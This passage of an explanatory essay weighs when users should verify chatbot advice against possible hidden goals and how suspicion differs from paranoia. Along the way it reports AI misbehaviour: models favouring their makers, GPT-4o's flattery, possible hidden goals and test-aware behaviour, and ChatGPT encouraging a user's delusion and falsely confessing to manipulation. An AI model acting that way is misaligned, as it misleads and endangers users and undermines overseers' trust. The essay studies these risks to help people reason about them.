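*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured both errors in the same people. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They rejected wrong advice only somewhat more often than correct advice (39% against 28%). A check that relies on the user's own feeling therefore risks rejecting good advice. If checking leads her to reject one good recommendation in ten, each worth $100, the cost of the check rises from $10 to about $20, and the threshold in the savings example doubles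 to 0.5%.

General wariness may also keep people from something useful. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 21% of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. Among all who used them for health, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful. But people can find wrong information helpful, and those who expected to benefit were more likely to try chatbots.

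Medical Economics reports an argument from the medical journal *JAMA* that where AI working alone consistently beats people working alone, it also beats people and AI working together, because people wrongly override it. That would be a reason to defer to the best systems, but such comparisons test advice that nobody has slanted. Human oversight may lower accuracy on ordinary cases and still be worth having as protection against a hidden goal.

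### Three suspects and three levels of stakes

The level of suspicion that justifies a check falls quickly as the stakes rise. Suppose a user is booking a flight, where the stakes are between those of the kettle and the savings. A slanted recommendation could cost the user an extra $200, and a $4 check would catch 80% of slanted recommendations. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the recommendation is slanted exceeds 2.5%, which is $4 divided by 80% of $200.

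| Suspect | Illustrative chance of harm in this decision | Kettle, $5 at stake (threshold 25%) | Flight, $200 at stake (threshold 2.5%) | Savings, $5,000 at stake (threshold 0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's goal | 5% | Don't check | Check | Check |
| Planted goal | 1% | Don't check | Don't check | Check |
| Model's own goal | 0.5% | Don't check | Don't check | Check |

A company's goal gets the highest figure because some companies have changed answers without telling users, and companies gain when customers buy. That figure should fall towards zero for questions where the company has nothing to sell. A planted goal is more likely when the chatbot reads web pages that a seller could have written. A model's own goal gets the lowest figure because nobody has documented a model on sale keeping a lasting goal secret, though some have shown cruder tendencies such as flattery.

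The best check also depends on who or what is suspected. A rival's chatbot can expose a company's goal, but it may read the same doctored web page, or share a tendency produced by training methods that all the companies use. If the rival's chatbot caught only 30% of harms from a model's own goal, the savings threshold would rise from 0.25% to 0.67%, and asking it would no longer be worthwhile. When an agent spends money by itself, comparing answers afterwards is too late, so the user needs a spending limit or the right to approve payments.

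She can consult an independent source without first deciding which suspect she fears most. A product test exposes a bad recommendation whoever slanted it, so she can add together the probabilities for each suspect and the chance of an honest mistake. If the chance of an honest mistake in the savings advice is 3%, a $10 check saves $120 on average (0.03 × 0.8 × 5,000), even if hidden goals don't exist.

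Her losses also depend on how closely she would follow the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 South Korean pension savers either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation for a hypothetical pension pot. The savers' final choices differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. If following slanted advice fully would cost $5,000, someone who moved 37% of the way might lose about $1,850. The threshold for checking would then be about 0.7%, which is still low.

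People seem able to adjust their vigilance in this way when they have a reason to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants paid for accuracy sought AI advice less, overrode it more often and got more answers right. But they remained overconfident, admitting ignorance much less often than people without AI.

### Where do the starting numbers come from?

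One objection is that nobody has a sound starting probability, so the calculation presents a guess as a result. Published research doesn't supply one. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on other companies, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google were not. Four companies in seven might suggest a starting figure above 50%, but Parikh found no favouritism towards companies' other products. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's forecast was about 3 percentage points more favourable to AI progress when a post carried Anthropic's name, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 4 points less favourable when the post carried Google's. The starting figure depends heavily on which of these behaviours the user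 thinks is most like the one she is worried about.

The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, and intuition is a poor guide to it. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students rated possible reasons why a chatbot that was always wrong had misled them. They gave honest error (5.7 out of 7) almost the same score as deliberate deception (5.9). A user's sense that an answer is dishonest may therefore be very weak evidence.

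These are good reasons not to take a figure such as 12% literally, but a decision often needs much less precision. Three people who start at 1%, 5% and 20% would move to about 2.5%, 12% and 38% after the photo-app recommendation. If they apply those figures to the other purchases, all three should check the savings advice, and only the most suspicious should check the kettle. The two more suspicious people should check the flight, which is a borderline case for the third. The guess matters when the plausible range includes values on both sides of a threshold, and then it is worth looking for better evidence. Two people who write down their inputs can also see whether they disagree about the probability of a hidden goal or about how much they stand to lose.

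### Harms too small for anyone to check

A second objection is harder to answer by looking only at each user's own losses, because a slant too small for one person to check for can still cost users a lot in total. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*. Suppose a chatbot with that many users slanted its answers slightly, costing each person 10 cents a week. A $1 check that prevented 80% of the loss would save a user 8 cents, so she shouldn't check even if she were certain of the slant. Together, the users would lose $23 million a week, or about $1.2 billion a year.

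She would also be unlikely to notice. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to show that some models treat their makers leniently, and they stress that normal use would not reveal it. In that case, the harm is to the public's beliefs about powerful companies, which is hard to describe as any one person's loss.

The objection is right that users who each consider only their own losses will check too little, but the same method works for the public as a whole. If an audit cost $2 million and had an even chance of catching the slant, it would pay for itself within a year as long as the probability of a slant was above about 0.3% (2 ÷ (0.5 × 1,200)). No user would pay for that alone, so a regulator, a consumer organisation or a university has to do it for everyone. A user can report an odd recommendation to one of them in a few minutes, and the report may be worth more to other people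 than to her.

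## When does suspicion become paranoia?

The calculations for deciding when to check a chatbot's advice work only if evidence can lower as well as raise the user's credence that the chatbot has a hidden goal. Some people's suspicion only grows, because they take every answer as further proof of such a goal. Philosophers who study conspiracy theories have tried to identify what is wrong with holding a belief this way, and psychologists have studied what makes people prone to it.

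Most of these philosophers define a conspiracy as a group of people working together in secret towards some end. A hidden goal set by a company would usually involve a conspiracy, because several employees would have to agree to favour a kettle manufacturer and keep quiet about it. A goal added by one tamperer working alone would not, and neither would a goal that arose in training, unless people at the company found it and agreed to hide it. The philosophy is therefore most useful for judging suspicion of companies, while the psychology applies to all three sources of a hidden goal.

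### Judging each accusation on its evidence

In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, Pigden attacks the view that sensible people should neither believe conspiracy theories nor investigate them. Anyone who knows some history believes in plots, such as Brutus and Cassius's secret plan to murder Caesar, and it is hard to stage a coup without conspiring. Businesses conspire too. Pigden quotes Adam Smith's remark that when people in the same trade meet, the conversation ends in "a conspiracy against the publick". He concludes that theories involving conspiracies are not much more likely to be false than other explanations of the same events.

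Pigden's argument is convincing for coups, which nobody could carry out by accident. It is less convincing for a chatbot's poor kettle recommendation, because chatbots often make ordinary mistakes. The argument gives the buyer a reason to investigate whether secret payments influenced the recommendation, but no reason to think this as likely as a mistake.

Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, also argues that people should assess each theory separately, and adds that a record of deceit makes further deceit more plausible. By that reasoning, someone who learns that Anthropic planned to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling users can reasonably think hidden restrictions more likely. Dentith also argues that if a rebuttal depends entirely on evidence the public can't see, people should stay agnostic about how much that evidence proves. A reader who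 gives limited weight to METR's October assessment because Anthropic removed much of the evidence is following this advice and isn't being paranoid.

Some critics dismiss conspiracy theories because too many people would have to keep the secret. The physicist David Robert Grimes built a mathematical model of how long plots of different sizes can last before a participant gives them away. Dentith objects that in all three real cases Grimes used, including mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the people who exposed the secret were not conspirators. Plot size is also a poor argument against many suspicions about chatbots, because the suspected act may require only a few people. According to xAI, a single employee added the instruction for Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump.

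### When the plot keeps growing

A secret that began with one employee may later need many more people to protect it. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, thinks some conspiracy theories become unwarranted this way. His main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Doubters pointed to reports that nobody from the ATF, a federal law-enforcement agency, had been in the building, and found it strange that the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, drove away in a car without licence plates.

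Keeley uses the term "errant data" for facts that the accepted explanation leaves out or seems to contradict. A conspiracy theory can explain these facts as well as the rest, which makes it attractive. But Keeley points out that even the best theory shouldn't fit all the data, because some of the data will be wrong. Anyone who uses a chatbot every day will get a few odd answers, whether or not the chatbot has a hidden goal.

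Keeley doesn't fault conspiracy theories for being unfalsifiable, though many people complain that believers can dismiss any contrary evidence as part of a cover-up. Physicists can assume that particles aren't trying to avoid detection, but people sometimes are. President Nixon obstructed the Watergate investigation, and investigators who had dropped their suspicion at the first contrary evidence might never have uncovered the plot.

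Suspicion becomes paranoia when the supposed cover-up has to keep expanding. If the FBI investigates the ATF and reports no plot, a believer has to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and then the journalists who also failed to report one. Most of what anyone knows comes from institutions like these, so someone who distrusts all of them to save one theory loses her grounds for believing almost anything else.

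Suppose the kettle buyer suspects that a company takes secret payments. A consumer magazine tests the company's chatbot and finds no slant, a rival company looks for evidence and finds none, and a regulator reads the contracts and clears the company. She could suppose that the company has corrupted any one of them. But if each had a 1 in 5 chance of joining a cover-up, and they acted independently, the chance of all three joining would be 1 in 125. The rival would also be giving up a good opportunity to embarrass a competitor. A cover-up by all three would be more likely if they depended on the company for their information, so she needs to ask how independent they are.

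Pigden replies that many of the theories people dismiss require far less lying than Keeley supposes. His argument is a good reason to count how many people would have to lie in each case, but it doesn't help someone who has to assume more liars every time another investigation finds nothing.

### Beliefs that no evidence can change

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, argues that the fault lies in how a person holds a belief. She calls a belief in a conspiracy self-insulated if the believer uses the conspiracy itself to dismiss any contrary evidence they could normally come across. Two people can therefore believe the same accusation, one reasonably and the other not.

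She uses the rules of probability to explain why insulation is irrational. Evidence leaves a credence unchanged only when the believer is already certain, which nobody can rationally be about a secret plot, or when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the plot exists. A believer can make that true of all possible evidence only by keeping the theory very vague. "Somebody is using this chatbot for something, and they're hiding it" is compatible with anything the buyer might discover, so it doesn't lead her to expect any particular answer from the chatbot. By contrast, "This chatbot ranks kettles by what manufacturers pay" predicts that the ranking will change when the payments do, so a test could count against it.

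Few people may be as stubborn as Napolitano's definition requires. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI model, which answered each person's own arguments with evidence, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. Most believers were evidently not fully insulated from evidence. The definition is still useful for spotting extreme cases, and it gives people a reason to state their suspicions precisely.

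Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that should make people hesitate to believe a conspiracy theory:

- It contradicts an official account that relevant experts support.
- It contradicts what most independent experts think.
- Its supporters adjust it to fit contrary evidence without deriving anything new that they could test.
- It attributes motives so freely that it could explain any behaviour.

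The first two will rarely apply to a shop's chatbot, because no independent expert has examined it and the official account is just the company's word. The other two matter more. Human motives are hard to establish, and people know even less about what training might have produced in a model, so someone who is free to invent an aim for it can find one that fits any answer it gives.

Noordhof also distinguishes doubting an official account from believing a rival one. Good reasons to distrust a government may justify disbelieving what it says, but they are poor reasons to believe a particular conspiracy theory. Likewise, disbelieving a company's denial that it takes secret payments is no reason to believe that it does.

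### Suspicion as politics

In *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), the British philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that the function of these conspiracy theories is political propaganda, often for extremist causes, and that antisemitism runs through many of them. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them only as attempts to explain something. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a 1903 forgery about a supposed Jewish plot to rule the world, helped to justify massacres and does not deserve a fair hearing as a hypothesis.

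Stories about who secretly controls AI could serve a political purpose, and readers have reason to be wary of one that blames an ethnic or religious group instead of naming a company and an act that can be checked. But most suspicion of chatbots isn't like this, and an accusation can be true even if it is politically useful. Complaints about Grok's instructions suited Elon Musk's opponents, for example, but anyone could read the instructions.

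In a later article, *Conspiracy Theories* (2023), Cassam adds that these theories are typically speculative and the work of amateurs. By contrast, professional journalists with a well-placed source exposed Watergate. Amateurs have done rather better with chatbots. Ordinary users found the line in Grok's system prompt and noticed GPT-4o's flattery because they were using the products, but they had no way to find out who had intended either. Cassam accepts that people can regard a type of theory with suspicion and still examine individual cases, so on this point he is closer to Dentith than their argument suggests.

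### Feeling watched and powerless

Paranoia is more personal than belief in a conspiracy. The survey *Are people noticing excessive mistrust in others and how do they understand it?* defines it as a lasting but mistaken belief that people or organisations mean to harm you. This definition is hard to apply to oneself, because a paranoid person thinks the threat is real.

Mild paranoid thoughts are common. In 2005 Daniel Freeman and colleagues published a survey of 1,202 British university students. *Ever-present threats from information technology* reports that 30% to 40% of the students worried about how others saw them, 10% to 30% had mild persecutory thoughts, and 5% had strong ones every week. Students may not be typical, but a survey of adults in England also found that more severe thoughts were less common. In the previous year, 18.6% had thought that people were against them, and 1.8%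 had thought there might be a plot to cause them serious harm. An occasional suspicious thought about a chatbot is therefore not a sign of illness.

Circumstances can make paranoid thoughts more likely. In the 1990s the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer argued that people who feel watched, or who are unsure of their standing, brood over how others treat them and start to read ill intent into neutral acts. He called this misreading the sinister attribution error. He found that graduate students spent much more time brooding about their relationship with their supervising professors than the professors did. The professors had less to worry about because they had power over the students' careers.

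*Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking* (Saalfeld, Ramadan and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 2,030 people, in which participants interacted with someone whose action could have been harmless or hostile. They saw more harmful intent in it when the other person had a higher social rank or belonged to an opposing political group. People who were already paranoid saw more harmful intent overall, but the other person's rank didn't affect them more than it affected anyone else. Another experiment, *Paranoia and conspiracy*, found that people attribute more harmful intent to a group when its members seem closely united.

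Most AI users can't inspect the system or change how it behaves. The company may keep a record of what they type, and from outside it looks like a single powerful body. These conditions could make people uneasy about an honest company as well as a dishonest one, so their unease is poor evidence of dishonesty. It isn't evidence of honesty either, because the company might be exploiting the same lack of power that may make users suspicious.

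In 2019 Nichola Raihani and Vaughan Bell argued that paranoia is an extreme form of a useful trait. Humans evolved among rival groups, and those who noticed a hostile alliance early were more likely to survive. *Conspiracy mentality, subclinical paranoia, and political conservatism are associated with perceived status threat* explains that this theory predicts more paranoia among people whose group is under threat. Researchers have found more of it among marginalised people and those who have experienced discrimination. They have also found more at the bottom and top of the social scale than in the middle, perhaps because people at the top fear losing their place.

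On this view, suspicion works like a smoke alarm, which is worth having even if most of its alarms are false. That is a good argument for taking simple precautions, but people don't conclude that the house is on fire every time the alarm sounds. The evolutionary explanation is also hard to test, and it doesn't show whether a particular company is dangerous.

### Expecting the rules to change

Paranoid people may also learn differently from events that have nothing to do with anyone's intentions. *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a card game. Players repeatedly choose from three decks with different odds of winning and try to find the best one. The experimenters warn them that the best deck may change, but don't say when or how often. Even the best deck sometimes loses, so a sensible player tolerates some losses but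 switches decks when they mount up.

Players who were more paranoid often switched decks right after winning. The researchers think these players expected the game to change so often that they could infer little about the next turn from a win. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* reports the same habit in a version where players chose between possible collaborators instead of decks. The strength of this link is uncertain. Paranoia accounted for about 13% of the variation in switching among the roughly 130 people who played the collaborator version, but only about 3% among some 450 people who played with cards in *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish that expecting change makes people paranoid.

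AI products change, sometimes overnight, so it is difficult to say how much change is too much to expect. But we can calculate what a given expectation implies. Suppose a thorough audit lowers a user's credence in a hidden goal from 10% to about 1%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 5% chance each month that the company will replace the system with one she knows nothing about, which would return her credence to 10%. After six months, her credence should have risen to about 3.5%. If she thinks the monthly chance is 50%, it should be back at 9.9%, and the audit is almost useless to her by then. Two people can therefore rationally disagree about an old audit, but they can check the company's release dates to see whose expectation is closer.

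### Four questions to ask about a suspicion

The philosophy and psychology suggest four tests that people can apply to their own suspicions. The tests assess how a person holds a belief, but they can't diagnose an illness.

Someone who suspects an AI system of pursuing hidden goals should be able to name something she could realistically find that would make her less confident. If she can't, she should make the suspicion more specific until she can.

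A clean audit should lower her suspicion, and the more hidden goals the audit can catch, the more it should fall. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden goal, and an auditor who never raises false alarms finds none. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would have a hidden goal and 900 would not. An audit that catches half of hidden goals would clear 50 of the 100 and all of the 900, so her estimate should fall to 50 ÷ 950, or about 5%. An audit that catches 90% would clear only 10 of the 100, so her estimate should fall to 10 ÷ 910, or about 1%.

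A member of the public may also suspect the auditor. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor would hide a bad result, she would expect an audit that finds 90% of hidden goals to reveal only 45% of them.

| Share of hidden goals the audit would find | Credence if she trusts the auditor | If there is a 50% chance the auditor would hide a finding | If the auditor would certainly hide it |
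|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 10% |

Even serious doubts about the auditor should leave her less suspicious than before. She can stay at 10% only if she is certain that the auditor would hide a finding. Partly distrusting several auditors doesn't justify staying there either. If three of them independently performed the 90% audit, and she thought each had a 50% chance of hiding a finding, their clean reports should bring her down to about 1.8%. A clean report should raise her suspicion only if auditors were more likely to give one to a system with hidden goals than to a system without them, which is hard to imagine.

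Remaining suspicious after a favourable audit is paranoid only if the audit could have found what the person suspects. Someone who still suspects secret payments after a favourable report from METR, which doesn't look for them, is reasoning correctly.

**Does the suspicion assume a plot when an incentive or an error would explain the behavior?** GPT-4o flattered people because training had rewarded approval, and nobody had to plan it. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* describes a game in which one player decided how to divide money and others guessed why. More paranoid participants were more likely to suspect that the player wanted to leave others worse off, even when acting on that wish would have cost the player money. Greed is usually a better guess about a company's motive than malice. If greed is the motive, the AI's answers should be slanted where the company has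 something to sell.

Suspicion is more likely to be paranoid when it centres on oneself. Paranoia and belief in conspiracy theories overlap, but *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid* found that they are separate tendencies with different psychological predictors. Other customers can check a claim that a chatbot overcharges everyone, but someone who thinks it is persecuting her has to explain why it would pick her out from hundreds of millions of users. People can be singled out for a reason. The travel assistants that Wu and colleagues tested recommended sponsored flights more often to customers who seemed well off, and a journalist investigating a company might have good reason to think it was watching her. Without such a reason, the belief should start with a very low probability.

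### Do phones listen in order to choose advertisements?

Many people believe that their phones secretly record conversations to help companies target advertisements. They mention cat food to a friend and then see an advertisement for it. The belief passes the first test because it predicts that phones will send audio or transcripts when nobody has asked them to.

*Panoptispy* (2018), a study by Elleen Pan and colleagues, looked for secret recording in 17,260 Android apps by examining their code, running many of them automatically and monitoring what they sent. It found no app that secretly recorded sound and sent it out, but some sent images or recordings of the screen to other companies without telling the user. The study could have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone first, or one that listened only in circumstances the automatic tests didn't create. Its results should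 make someone who believes that apps secretly listen less confident, but they don't rule it out.

Later news gave some encouragement to people who believe their devices listen to them to target ads. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that the marketing arm of Cox Media Group was advertising a service that supposedly targeted ads using conversations near people's devices. The company then denied listening to anyone. The pitch is weak evidence that the service worked, because sellers exaggerate, but it does show that someone thought advertisers would pay for it. In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings that its assistant Siri had made after switching on by accident. Apple denied using them for advertising. The case is good evidence that devices sometimes record people by mistake, but much weaker evidence that companies deliberately listen to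 people to target ads.

The third test counts most heavily against the belief. Advertisers already know a great deal from people's searches, purchases and location, so they have less need to listen. Coincidence explains some cases too. If someone sees 50 advertisements a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something she has just talked about, she should expect a match every 20 days, which she will remember while forgetting the advertisements that didn't match.

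Believing that phones listen to conversations is therefore probably an ordinary mistake. The belief usually concerns everybody's phone, and the believer may change her mind when she hears about the evidence. She moves closer to paranoia if she replies that phones stop listening whenever researchers are watching, without looking for evidence that they do. The reply isn't absurd, since Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. But the suspicion that cars behaved differently in tests could be checked by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, and researchers who did so had found far more pollution than the laboratory results implied. Someone who thinks a phone or an AI model recognises tests should likewise look for a difference between its tested and untested behaviour.

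### When a chatbot confesses

Another user presses a chatbot until it admits that it secretly works for advertisers, and he posts the exchange as proof. Chatbots with no planted goal also make such confessions, so this one is weak evidence. He can find his mistake by asking himself what he would have concluded from a denial. If he would have called it a lie, he would have counted either answer as confirmation.

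A chatbot's confession and its denial can't both be evidence that it has a hidden goal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has one, and that it would confess 30% of the time if it did and 25% of the time if it didn't. A confession should raise their estimate to about 12%, and a denial should lower it to about 9%. Both changes are small because a chatbot with a hidden goal is only slightly more likely to confess than one without.

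Someone who distrusts everything a chatbot says except the statement that supports his theory is more credulous than paranoid. He fails the tests if he then dismisses anyone who gets the opposite answer as part of the plot.

### Delusions that involve chatbots

A person with a persecutory delusion believes that harm is going to occur and that others intend it, according to the review *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*. Such delusions are at the far end of a range that includes everyday suspicion, but they are much more distressing. Almost half of the people who have them report psychological well-being in the lowest 2% of the population.

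In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. One of his imagined patients believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through a chatbot it controlled. The idea that a state might misuse a chatbot isn't delusional in itself. The warning signs would be that the patient thought he was the target, had no reason to think so, and nothing could reassure him.

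Newspapers have since reported real cases, in which the chatbot often contributed to the delusion as well as appearing in it. In June 2025 *The New York Times* described a Manhattan accountant whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe that he was living in a false world and had to escape it. When he accused it of lying, it said that it had manipulated him on purpose and had done the same to 12 other people. He believed that too. He was right that the chatbot had dangerously misled him. But a chatbot answering one user can't normally see what happened to others, and a model that has learned to agree with people and continue their stories would produce such a confession without any plan to harm anyone.

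It is unclear how often this happens. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the figure doesn't measure how many had delusions about the chatbot itself. Someone in this state needs help from a person, preferably a clinician. Working through probabilities won't treat them, and asking the chatbot whether it is persecuting them could make things worse.

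### Who gets called paranoid

Companies and politicians can use words like "paranoid" to avoid answering a question. Pigden gives the example of Tony Blair, who as British prime minister dismissed the claim that President Bush had talked of bombing the broadcaster al-Jazeera by calling it a conspiracy theory. At the time, the government was prosecuting people for leaking a memo about that conversation. Napolitano doubts that the label does as much damage as Pigden fears, citing research in which calling something a conspiracy theory didn't make people less likely to believe it. But even if the label changes nobody's opinion, it could discourage journalists from investigating or employees from speaking up.

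An AI company has a vested interest in its critics being wrong, so its calling them paranoid is weak evidence that they are. At the start of June 2026, a researcher who complained that an AI company planned to secretly weaken its answers to him might have sounded paranoid to his colleagues. Days later, Anthropic published a document saying that it would do this for some requests. Without evidence, the researcher would still have been guessing, but his colleagues would have been wrong to treat his suspicion as a symptom of paranoia.

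Scores on a paranoia questionnaire can mislead in a similar way. A person who has faced discrimination may agree that people are against her because some of them are, and the questionnaire can't always distinguish her from someone who is imagining it. The same four questions are fairer because they also apply to people who trust the company. Someone who explains away every scandal as a misunderstanding, and can't say what would make her less confident in the company's honesty, is as closed to evidence as a conspiracy theorist.
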